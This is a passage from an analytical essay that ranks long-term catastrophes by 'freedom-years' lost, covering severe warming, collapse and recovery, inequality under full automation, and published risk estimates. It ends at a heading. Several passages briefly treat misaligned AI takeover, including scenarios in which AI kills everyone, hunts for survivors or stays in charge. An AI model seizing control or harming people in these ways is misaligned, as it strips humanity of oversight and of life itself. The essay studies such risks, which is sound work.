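In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They proposed studying extreme long-term states of the Earth, mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and how climate change might combine with other threats. In a later chapter, Kemp reports that fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature in IPCC reports concern warming of 3°C or more, although most IPCC authors in one survey expected at least that much by 2100. Beard and Kemp attribute this neglect to the focus on the Paris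 targets, the difficulty of modelling a much hotter world, scientists' fear of seeming alarmist, and a worry that frightening research makes people give up.

Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that catastrophic scenarios already get plenty of attention. Thousands of studies use RCP8.5, an emissions pathway that assumes enormous growth in coal use and now looks implausible. Both sides could be right, because researchers have often modelled crops or heatwaves under very high emissions but have much less often traced what might follow for governments, trade and war. Other critics worried that a focus on catastrophe would harm democratic climate policy, and Kemp and colleagues answered that the two are compatible.

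Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes the highest temperatures less likely this century but doesn't rule them out. GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), a Polish report on the UN's October findings, gives a 10% chance of warming above 3.4°C. But serious changes seem possible at lower temperatures than scientists once thought. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* concluded that warm-water coral reefs are already passing the point at which large-scale loss becomes self-sustaining. Kemp describes a simple model in which the loss of certain low clouds adds about 8°C, at carbon dioxide levels the atmosphere could approach by 2100. That much additional warming would be catastrophic, but a single simple model is weak evidence for it.

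No scientific body has properly assessed whether climate change could kill everyone. In a review of popular books, Kemp reports that the journalist Mark Lynas thinks 4°C of warming could threaten global collapse and 5–6°C human extinction. Ord gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could directly cause civilisation to collapse. Kemp finds Ord and MacAskill the least convincing, partly because he rejects Ord's definition of existential risk. Their doubts about direct effects still seem reasonable, because some land would remain cool enough to farm in nearly any scenario. The more plausible routes to extinction therefore involve other dangers.

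### War, failing institutions and double counting

Beard and Kemp argue that 3°C of warming might be manageable in a world with adaptive technology, trust and cooperation, but catastrophic in one with deep inequality, conflict and autonomous weapons. Kemp's chapter includes a small historical example, the Maya city of Caracol, which went through two similar droughts. It survived the first with few signs of trouble, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to be that war and inequality had already weakened the city before the second drought. Modern studies likewise find that climate change can worsen conflict where government is weak or ethnic divisions are deep, though nobody knows whether this would hold at much higher temperatures.

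The response to warming can also be dangerous. Governments might spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which Kemp considers the cheapest and most likely form of large-scale climate engineering. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, decades of warming that the particles had masked could arrive within a few years, when survivors were least able to cope. Beard and Kemp also warn that leaders may abuse emergency powers, though any lasting dictatorship that resulted would be scored as a separate end state.

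Suppose the chance of nuclear war this century is 5% without further warming and 6% with it. A score for climate change should include the extra percentage point, and a score for nuclear war should include all 6%. Adding these would give 7%, which counts the extra point twice. The same problem arises if a war happens only because a drought coincides with a border dispute. Preventing either the drought or the dispute would prevent the war, so each measure deserves full credit when we consider it alone, but adding the credits would count one war twice.

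### Would people recover from a collapse?

Here a collapse means that states, industry and long-distance trade break down across most of the world. What survivors have left depends on the cause. A nuclear war would destroy cities and reduce the sunlight that crops need. Kemp cites estimates that a full-scale war could cause more than five billion casualties. A pandemic might kill as many people but leave machines, libraries and fields intact. A collapse caused by climate change might leave more people alive, but with less good farmland and a climate that is still changing.

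Survivors would need communities large enough to have healthy children and preserve skills, as well as seeds, tools and a climate stable enough for farming. To rebuild an industrial society, they would also need metals, plenty of energy and enough peace to trade.

Civilisation might recover even if 99% of people died. About 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive three thousand years ago, and unlike people then, they would have modern crops, books, and proof that engines and vaccines are possible. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so it doesn't seem to have depended on one stroke of luck. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population without ending European civilisation, and Hiroshima regained its pre-bomb population in little more than a decade. These two examples are weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse, because Hiroshima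 had help from the rest of Japan and medieval Europeans mostly grew their own food. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help, and most people today have never farmed.

Depleted resources are a better reason to doubt recovery. The first industrial societies relied on coal that people could dig out with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. But the world still has about a trillion tonnes of proven coal reserves, some of them close to the surface. Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal, which shows that an industry can partly do without coal. Metals would often be easier to get than they were in 1800, since ruined cities would contain large amounts of steel and copper. Scarce fuel would therefore probably slow recovery rather than prevent it.

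Climate change could also help survivors in one way. Kaufhold and colleagues note that emissions could significantly delay the next ice age. If farming can begin only in warm periods, as Baum and colleagues suggest, people who lost agriculture might have longer to reinvent it. The extra time would help little if they lost it because of extreme heat or unstable rainfall.

### Would a recovered society be as free?

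After a collapse, an industrial economy can return long before freedom does. Stalin's Soviet Union industrialised quickly, and most large farming societies before 1800 relied on slavery, serfdom or other forced labour. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that abolition depended heavily on particular campaigns and could easily have failed to happen. If he is right, a second industrial civilisation might keep slaves.

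In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that ordinary people were often healthier and less oppressed after early states fell, because those states had mainly served their rulers. He expects a modern collapse to be far worse, since people depend on complex systems for food and their governments have nuclear weapons. Even if he is right about the past, freedom from rulers is only one part of freedom, since people who govern themselves may still have no medicine and nowhere to go.

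The exit rate has to be based on the return of freedom, as it was for fallen dictatorships. Suppose industry takes 500 years to return on average, and half of the rebuilt societies are as free as the baseline from the start. If the rest reach that level at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss lasts 1,000 years, twice as long as the industrial recovery.

### A range for severe warming and collapse

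The scores below use the same sheet as before and are judgements about an average year. The two climate rows assume that institutions survive, so they exclude losses from dictatorship or collapse.

| | Options | Protection | Self-government | *d*, equal weights | *d*, mostly options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of about 3°C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Warming of 5°C or more | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
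| Collapse, per survivor | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

People could reasonably choose values from 0.03 to 0.4 for severe warming and from 0.5 to 0.8 for life after a collapse. The next table gives three possible exit rates for each outcome, with a rough probability in brackets. The losses use equal weights and the usual background end rate of 1 in 100,000.

| | Fast exit | Slower exit | Very slow exit | Expected duration | Freedom-years lost, all time | Freedom-years lost, first 10,000 years |
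|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3°C | 1 in 200 (70%) | 1 in 1,000 (25%) | 1 in 10,000 (5%) | 840 years | 59 | 48 |
| 5°C or more | 1 in 200 (40%) | 1 in 1,000 (40%) | 1 in 10,000 (20%) | 2,300 years | 620 | 460 |
| Collapse | 1 in 300 (60%) | 1 in 3,000 (30%) | 1 in 100,000 (10%) | 6,050 years | 3,600 | 1,160 |

The collapse row assumes that the population soon returns to its baseline size. If it stayed at a tenth of that size, with each person 40% as free, 4% of baseline freedom would remain. On the total view, *d* would then be 0.96 and the all-time loss about 5,800 freedom-years. On a wide person-affecting view, people who are never born lose nothing, so *d* would be 0.06 and the loss about 400 freedom-years, including about 36 for the people who died in the disaster. The two estimates converge as the population recovers.

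A weakened humanity might also die out before it recovered. On the total view, a 3% chance of this would add about 3,000 freedom-years to the loss from collapse, nearly doubling the figure in the table.

Climate change also does much of its expected harm through other disasters. If 3°C of warming raised the chance of collapse by one percentage point, that would add 36 lost freedom-years to the 59 lost directly. Treating Ord's 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction would add another 100 lost freedom-years on the total view.

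## Adding lasting inequality to the comparison

The losses scored so far are averages over the whole population, so halving everyone's freedom scores the same as taking all freedom from half of humanity. Inequality can also make a catastrophe more likely, and it can make a bad outcome last longer if the people who gain from that outcome have the power to maintain it.

The effects of lasting inequality belong in different parts of the calculation. An uneven loss changes how bad each year is, an entrenched elite lowers the exit rate (*h*), and a society that handles danger badly has a higher chance of disaster. Adding a general penalty for inequality would count the same harm twice.

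### Scoring an uneven loss

Suppose everyone has a freedom of 1 in the baseline. In hypothetical future A, everyone has 0.5. In hypothetical future B, a tenth of the population have 3.2 and the rest have 0.2. Average freedom is 0.5 in both futures, so the freedom loss (*d*) is the same 0.5, although nine in ten people are much less free in B than in A.

Someone who values strict equality will prefer A. Future C is the same as B except that the top tenth have also fallen to 0.2. C is perfectly equal, so a strict egalitarian has to call it an improvement on B, even though it helps nobody. This is the levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Egalitarians usually answer that equality is only one value among several, so C can be better in one respect and worse overall. Their critics don't think it is better in any respect. The objection has less force if the top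 tenth's freedom includes power over everyone else, because taking that power away would make other people freer.

Herbert Spencer and John Rawls proposed giving everyone the greatest equal freedom. Schmidt objects that some inequality seems acceptable if people would have far less freedom in total without it. Steiner would deny that equality can reduce total freedom, because he thinks the total is fixed. Carter replies that it can vary, and it plainly does when population size can change.

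A second approach sets a minimum. Ferretti argues that respect for persons requires us to guarantee everyone, including future people, a certain measure of freedom. If the minimum is 0.3, everyone in A meets it but only a tenth of the people in B do. If it is 0.6, nobody in A meets it, and B looks slightly better because a tenth of its people still do. The ranking therefore depends on the minimum chosen. This approach also ignores how far below the minimum people are, so it works better as a warning beside the main score than as the score itself.

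Schmidt prefers priority weighting, which gives more weight to a gain in freedom when it goes to someone who has less. One simple method is to average the square roots of each person's freedom. A scores √0.5, or 0.71. B scores 0.1 × √3.2 + 0.9 × √0.2, or 0.58.

| | Average freedom | Average of square roots | Share below 0.3 | Share below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone has 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0% | 100% |
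| B: a tenth have 3.2, the rest 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 90% | 90% |
| C: everyone has 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |

With these weights, a small gain for someone at 0.2 counts four times as much as the same gain for someone at 3.2. The top tenth in B would need a freedom of about 9.3 for B to be as good as A, and average freedom in B would then be more than twice as high as in A. Levelling down never counts as an improvement, because every gain has a positive weight. The square root is an arbitrary choice, so it is worth also trying weights that favour the worst off more strongly and less strongly.

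Priority weighting has the side effect of making extinction look worse compared with a partial loss that everyone shares equally. If a dictatorship takes 60% of everyone's freedom, the square root of the remaining 0.4 is 0.63, so the weighted loss is 0.37 instead of 0.6. Extinction still leaves nothing, so on the total view its loss is still 1. Comparing a weighted loss for one outcome with an unweighted loss for another would be a mistake.

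### How wealth and power sustain each other

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a loop between wealth and political power. People who own a large share of the economy can influence who governs, what the laws are and how courts apply them. They use this influence to protect or increase their share, which gives them more influence. Schmidt and Juijn (2023), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, add that people in very unequal societies can become more tolerant of inequality, and that children's incomes there usually depend more on their parents' position. They also cite studies in which inequality weakens institutions, which increases inequality further.

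The loop can break. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a LessWrong essay, points out that landowning aristocracies began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the state. Within 100 to 200 years they had minor influence at most, and in many countries this happened peacefully. One reason was that the most valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways. Most of the growth came from new firms, which the old families could not easily buy into. A commenter objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this overlooks the many noble families who lost everything.

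Whether the same families stay rich matters little for the ranking, because everyone else could be just as unfree under a changing elite. Industrialists replaced landowners without making wealth equal. The decline of the aristocracy is therefore good evidence that a particular elite can fall, but weaker evidence that inequality will end.

### Could AI make ownership permanently decisive?

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started a debate about whether AI would remove the main limits on this loop. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* begins with Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Machines used to need workers, so when the rich accumulated more machines, each one earned less, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands,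 and wages rose. But if robots and AI could do all the work, more machines would no longer raise the value of labour, and nearly all income would go to the machines' owners.

Ownership is already very unequal. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the Gini for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

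If the rich also earned more on their investments, the gap would keep growing. Suppose one family earns 6% a year, another earns 5%, and both reinvest everything. The ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's grows 2.6-fold in a century and about 114-fold in five. Few fortunes have grown like this for long, because heirs spend them and wars destroy them. Trammell and Patel think a more stable world, trusts that limit what heirs can spend, and owners who never die could remove these checks. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machinery with cheap labour.

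Later research supports part of this argument. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which machines need instructions from either people or AI. Once AI can supply all the instructions, hardware (computers and robots) becomes the scarce resource, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Then only policies that spread the ownership of capital, or the income from it, reduce inequality for long. If AI remains a tool that needs people, workers keep a substantial share of income.

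The economist Brian Albrecht thinks labour's share is unlikely to fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if capital kept growing without limit. Capital could keep growing only if its return stayed high enough, forever, to cover wear and tear and persuade people to keep saving. Shortages of land or energy could lower the return. Fast progress could also make machines obsolete sooner, so investors would need to earn more to replace them. The owners' share might therefore level off at 60%, 70% or 80%. Until then, taxing capital would hurt workers, because they would have fewer machines to work with.

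This is a good objection to the claim that the rich would eventually own nearly everything, but it is less reassuring about political power. If capital owners received 70% of all income, and the richest 1% owned the same proportion of all capital as they now own of publicly traded stock, their capital alone would bring them about 38% of all income.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson questions whether ownership would matter at all. If robots could provide everything for everyone, he argues, people would hardly need to own any. He also doubts that such powerful AI would remain under human control and today's property law, and he expects people to keep paying for things other people make. Trammell and Patel partly answer this last point. Their argument doesn't require every job to disappear, only that machine-made alternatives be good enough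 that people don't shift most of their spending to human work.

Thompson's first point is strong if freedom consists only of personal options. But someone with plenty of everything may still depend on the owners' goodwill and have no say in the laws, which the scoring sheet counts separately. His doubts about property law could mean that the inequality wouldn't last, or that AI would take over, which has its own score. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz complains that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. The key assumption here is that human owners still control the machines and the law still protects those owners.

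### Could voters still redistribute?

Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier in some ways after full automation. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. The main obstacle is that owners could build their next robot factory in a country with lower taxes. Such a country might grow so fast that others could no longer pressure it. A tax on capital would therefore need close international cooperation.

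*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) finds that, in its model, taxing wealth lowers the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to 0.15, while income tax combined with a universal basic income barely changes it. In the model's AI-importing countries, foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the capital, which a tax on residents' wealth can't reach. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are better evidence about which taxes work than about how large the effects would be.

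Voters might also lose all their power once the economy no longer needed them. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might still have influence because they could cause destruction, for example with biological weapons. A commenter replied that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government which feared its citizens would want fewer of them, under tighter control. This seems right. If people's influence depended on being able to cause a pandemic rather than on being needed, other catastrophes would become more likely.

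The critics give good reasons to think a permanent ownership class is unlikely, but that unlikely case could still account for most of the expected loss, as in the earlier example of a regime that might be fragile or durable. If concentrated ownership removes 30% of freedom on average, with a 90% chance that the exit rate is 1 in 100 a year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is about 1,500 freedom-years. If the owners came to rule outright, the years after that would be counted under rule by a small group.

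### Inequality as a cause of catastrophe

Schmidt and Juijn ask whether less inequality would also make disasters less likely. They consider small reductions in income inequality within rich countries, after taxes and benefits, and leave global inequality and most questions about wealth to other researchers. They call their long-run case somewhat speculative.

Their main argument concerns institutions. Preventing pandemics or controlling dangerous technology benefits everybody, so markets are unlikely to pay for enough of it and governments have to. If a rich elite captures the government, it may serve industries such as oil and weapons instead. Good institutions also help against dangers that nobody has identified yet. Trust matters too, since people who distrust each other and the state are less willing to contribute to a common effort. A study by Matthew Kahn provides a little direct evidence,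 finding that more equal countries have fewer deaths in natural disasters after allowing for national income. But a country that handles earthquakes well may be no better at preventing nuclear war.

Polarisation is another possible link. Adam Bonica and colleagues compared income inequality with polarisation in the US House of Representatives and found correlations as high as 0.95, depending on the period. Other research connects polarisation with violent conflict, which makes nuclear war and arms races more likely. Schmidt and Juijn warn that polarisation may cause inequality, or that something else may cause both. Two things that rise steadily over the same decades will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so the 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks.

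Early studies linked greater inequality to lower emissions, but more recent ones find the opposite in rich countries. Inequality there may lead people to work longer hours and spend more to keep up with others, or concentrated economic power may block regulation. In poorer countries, inequality still goes with lower emissions, since many of the poorest people can't afford cars or much electricity. The climate argument for equality therefore doesn't apply worldwide, though that doesn't justify keeping people poor to cut emissions.

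For growth, Schmidt and Juijn rely mainly on a 2014 study by Federico Cingano for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He found that a Gini one point lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, goes with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. If that relationship were causal and lasted, a five-point reduction would raise growth from, say, 2% to 2.75%, and after fifty years the country would be 44% richer than it would otherwise have been. An effect that large calls for some caution, and Cingano's own review of earlier studies found about as many positive relationships between inequality and growth as negative ones.

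Faster growth also has an uncertain effect on catastrophic risk. It may bring dangerous technology sooner, but richer societies can spend more on safety and may find it easier to cooperate. The growth estimate therefore supports equality more for its benefits over the next few centuries than as a way to prevent extinction. Cingano found that the gap between the poorest 40% and everyone else slowed growth, but found no such effect when the very rich got richer, so we can infer little from these results about a world in which a few families own the robots.

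Even a small effect of inequality on the chance of extinction could matter on the total view. Suppose less inequality cut a 1% chance of extinction by a twentieth, to 0.95%. With the usual background end rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, this would save an expected 50 freedom-years, about as much as the direct loss from 3°C of warming. On a wide person-affecting view, it would save only 0.02. When we list outcomes, the chance of extinction already includes this benefit, so we should count it only when we compare policies.

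### Do rich donors make us safer?

Wealthy donors pay for a significant part of the work on existential risk, so one could argue that inequality makes everyone safer. Schmidt and Juijn reply that a modest reduction in income inequality would still leave enough large fortunes to fund this work. Donors can also give money without controlling the government.

That argument is convincing for small changes in income tax, but would be less so for a wealth tax that broke up the largest fortunes, unless governments replaced the lost donations. But large fortunes also pay for risky technology and lobbying against regulation, so the donations alone can't show that great wealth makes the world safer overall.

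Another version of the argument is that rich people are more patient and would govern with the distant future in mind. Schmidt and Juijn doubt this, because wanting a good return in twenty years is very different from caring about people in the year 4000. An elite that did care about those people might still be wrong about what they need, and by then voters might have no way to remove it.

### Inequality between generations

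Automation could widen the wealth gap between people alive at the same time. Young people now build wealth by saving from their wages. Trammell and Patel point out that without wages, young people would depend on gifts and inheritance, and that longer lifespans could delay inheritances by many years. Someone might be poor for most of her life and enormously rich at the end.

Strict equality has an odd implication for people who live centuries apart. If future people would be much freer than us, it counts their extra freedom as bad in one respect, although that freedom takes nothing from anyone. Priority weighting avoids this because it depends on how free each person is, not on how they compare with others. It can still favour people alive today. With square-root weights, an increase in freedom for someone who has 0.2 now counts 3.2 times as much as the same increase for a future person who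 would have 2.

The number of people helped can easily outweigh that advantage. If the future option would help ten thousand people but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, it would help ten people in expectation and would still be better. At 1 in 10,000, it would help only one in expectation, and helping the poor person would be better. Under these weights, the case for helping today's poorest is strongest when the future benefit is speculative and would go to people who are already free. The weights don't give today's poorest priority over the future subjects of a harsh dictatorship, whose freedom might be only 0.1.

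Floris gives a different reason to put people alive today first. He accepts that distant future people have rights against us now, but thinks their moral standing is lower than ours until they exist. In his view, we care about expected persons only because actual persons matter, much as the opportunity to educate poor children matters only because educating them does. When the interests at stake are equally weighty, he thinks the claims of people alive today should take priority.

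In one of Floris's cases, a government can spend its resources on preventing severe climate damage two thousand years from now or on feeding people who are hungry today. On his view, it should feed the hungry if the two interests are equally weighty, but prevent the climate damage if the alternative is only a trivial benefit for people today. His view therefore allows the long-term future to be one priority among several, but not the top priority.

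One can accept Floris's premise that actual persons are the source of the value without accepting that expected persons have weaker claims. A child who will almost certainly be born next year will need food as much as one born today. Floris also doesn't say how far larger numbers could make up for lower standing. If the lower standing reflected only the chance that future people will never exist, it would count that chance twice, because the background end rate already includes it. His argument mainly affects the choice between helping people now and helping people later. It does little to reorder disasters whose victims would all live in the distant future, since those victims all have the same kind of standing today.

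### When inequality changes the ranking

Inequality is most likely to change which of two outcomes ranks as worse when their average losses are similar and they last about as long. Suppose a world regime takes 30% of everyone's freedom, while severe warming takes 95% from a fifth of humanity and 10% from the rest, an average of 27%. The regime is worse by average loss, but with square-root weights the warming is worse (a loss of 0.20, against 0.16 for the regime).

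The weights rarely matter when durations are very different. If the warming had taken 27% from everyone, its weighted loss would have been 0.15, so the uneven distribution makes it only about a third worse. That increase is too small to offset the difference between a loss that lasts 800 years and one that lasts 25,000. The weights also make little difference to extinction, because it leaves everyone with nothing.

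Inequality can change the ranking much more by making a bad outcome last. Suppose the owners' dominance removes 40% of freedom on average. If that dominance has a 1 in 100 chance of ending each year, people lose about 40 freedom-years. If the owners use their wealth to block reform and the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, people lose about 3,600.

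## Combining the scores into a ranking

An outcome's score is its freedom loss (*d*) multiplied by its expected duration, which depends on the exit rate (*h*) and the background end rate (*b*):

lost freedom-years = *d*/(*h* + *b*)

The table applies the formula to five simple cases with illustrative inputs. Each case uses a single exit rate, not the mixture of possible rates used in the earlier estimates, and extinction uses its total-view score. The AI row assumes that half of takeovers kill everyone and the other half leave people in comfort. For the comfortable half, *d* is 0.3, which is about right if personal options get most of the weight.

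| | *d* | *h* per year | Freedom-years lost if *b* is 1/100,000 | Freedom-years lost if *b* is 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Very durable dictatorship | 0.8 | 1 in a million | 72,727 | 799 |
| Misaligned AI: extinction (half) | 1 | 0 | | |
| Misaligned AI: survival (half) | 0.3 | 1 in a million | | |
| Misaligned AI, average | | | 63,636 | 650 |
| Lasting climate damage | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 909 | 91 |
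| Thousand-year dictatorship | 0.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 792 | 400 |

For the durable dictatorship, the first result is 0.8 divided by 0.000011. For misaligned AI, it is half of 100,000 plus half of 27,273.

The last two outcomes swap ranks between the columns. If the baseline future would last only a thousand years on average, most of the harm from climate damage would not have time to occur, while the dictatorship would remove eight times as much freedom as climate damage in each remaining year. The ranks swap when *b* is about 1 in 35,000. Even in the first column, the two scores differ by only 15%, which is far too small a gap to rank them reliably when every input is a guess.

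### Where the order changes

A threshold is often more useful than a score, because readers can compare it with their own beliefs. Misaligned AI becomes worse than the durable dictatorship once extinction makes up more than 62.5% of its outcomes at the longer horizon, or 71% at the shorter one. Both figures depend on how we score life under the AI. With equal weights on the three components of freedom, comfortable AI rule has a *d* of 0.7 instead of 0.3, and the longer-horizon threshold falls to 25%.

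Climate damage would have to be 80 times as probable as the durable dictatorship to match its expected loss. A 0.5% chance of the dictatorship, for example, has the same expected loss as a 40% chance of climate damage. If the dictatorship is more than 1.25% likely, its expected loss is higher even if climate damage is certain. At the shorter horizon, climate damage would have to be only about 9 times as probable.

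### Three rankings that people confuse

The first table ranks outcomes by how bad they would be if they happened. Multiplying each loss by its probability ranks them by expected loss, which can give a very different order. Someone deciding where to send money needs a third ranking, by how much loss a little more spending would prevent. Here are the same five outcomes over the longer horizon, with invented probabilities and invented effects of spending an extra $1 billion.

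| | Loss if it happens | Chance | Expected loss | Share of the risk removed | Freedom-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, other causes | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Very durable dictatorship | 72,727 | 0.5% | 364 | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| Misaligned AI | 63,636 | 2% | 1,273 | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| Lasting climate damage | 909 | 50% | 455 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| Thousand-year dictatorship | 792 | 3% | 24 | 0.5% | 0.1 |

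Extinction is the worst outcome, misaligned AI has the largest expected loss, and another billion does the most good against the durable dictatorship. Climate damage ranks second by expected loss because it is a hundred times as likely as the durable dictatorship. It ranks last by the effect of spending because the example assumes climate work is already so well funded that another billion changes little.

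For the last kind of ranking, MacAskill and colleagues connect their framework to the common method of scoring problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The value of extra work is the value of progress (importance) multiplied by the progress that the extra work brings. Owen Cotton-Barratt splits this second factor into tractability, which is the progress from a given percentage increase in work, and neglectedness, which is 1 divided by the amount of work people already do. Suppose two fields would make equal progress if their budgets doubled, but one spends $10 million a year and the other $10 billion. An extra dollar then produces about a thousand times as much progress in the smaller field. This reasoning requires diminishing returns, because if every dollar bought the same progress, the size of the existing budget would be irrelevant.

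One problem can be much larger than another without deserving priority. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future would be worth 10% as much as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would gain 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Yet he gives the two kinds of work broadly similar priority, because he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve a future that is already going fairly well.

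### What the published rankings measure

The best-known comparison is in Ord's *The Precipice*, which estimates the chance that each cause will lead to an existential catastrophe within a century. The table compares it with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people. The institute's EA Forum post gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100.

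| | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | no figure | no figure |
| All causes | 16.7% | 9.05% | 1% |

Ord ranks causes by their chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. That matches a ranking by expected loss only if all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. In the first table, extinction and a very durable dictatorship are roughly equally bad, but Ord's estimates leave out disasters from which people recover.

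Toby Ord's estimates also give no separate figure for dictatorship. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he includes dystopias in a 1 in 50 chance for "other" human-caused risks, together with nanotechnology, aliens and a few more. It is unclear whether his 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" covers people who use obedient AI to seize power. We therefore can't tell from his numbers how likely he thinks a totalitarian lock-in is.

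*The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave in February 2024, gives no new risk estimates, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. He thinks the climate risk is lower, because emissions are well below the worst pathway and scientists now expect a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause 2.5–4°C of warming rather than 1.5–4.5°C. Only the change in emissions is evidence that effort works, because it came from what people did, whereas the new warming range showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

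He thinks the nuclear risk is higher because of the war in Ukraine, the coming expiry of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had provided about 45% of the field's funding. That withdrawal may also have made each remaining dollar more valuable. He found the changes in pandemics and AI too mixed to say whether those risks had risen or fallen. One of his reassuring points about AI, that language models are not agents by nature, is less reassuring now that companies run them as agents.

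In the tournament, the ranking of risks depended on whether the question was about catastrophe or extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the order reverses because an AI could hunt for survivors.

Using their figures, we calculate an expected loss from extinction alone of 380 freedom-years for AI and 74 for nuclear war. For nuclear war's total expected loss to equal AI's, the average catastrophe that people survive would have to cause a loss of about 14,000 freedom-years, nearly four times the earlier estimate for a worldwide collapse. This assumes that such catastrophes are equally bad whether AI or nuclear war causes them, which understates the expected loss from AI because an AI might stay in charge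 afterwards.

Both groups also said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or a hundred extra researchers. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk when asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were already spending anything on these dangers. The institute plausibly suggests that they thought AI needed less money in total but was further from having enough.

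Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the order of the risks as well as their size. Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction as engineered pandemics. Different definitions could explain part of this disagreement, but probably not all of it.

Newer surveys use other thresholds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, the estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause is 15%. The rapid scenario seems more relevant because AI is improving so fast.

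The same experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 of a much smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports another 2026 survey, in which "catastrophe" means at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the same word can refer to death tolls that differ 800-fold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of near-extinction by 2100, including about 3 percentage points from AI.

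The 2026 expert survey also comes closest to a forecast about dictatorship. If AI progress is rapid, the experts see roughly a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two now. But most past autocracies fell within decades, so we can infer little from this about a regime that might last a thousand years.

Governments mostly rank risks by likelihood and impact over a short period. The guide to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) lists a pandemic among the most significant risks. An earlier edition, *Risk assessments*, plots the chance of a plausible worst case against its impact on a scale from 1 to 5. A pandemic already scores 5 for impact, so one that killed everybody couldn't score higher. Jarvis (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the government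 treats AI as a long-term, or "chronic", risk and keeps a separate AI register that includes loss of control.

In a report that the US Congress required by law, RAND (2024) assessed six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It did not include lasting dictatorship. RAND estimated likelihood and consequences where it could, and expects the overall risk to keep rising over the next decade.

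### How far to trust the probabilities

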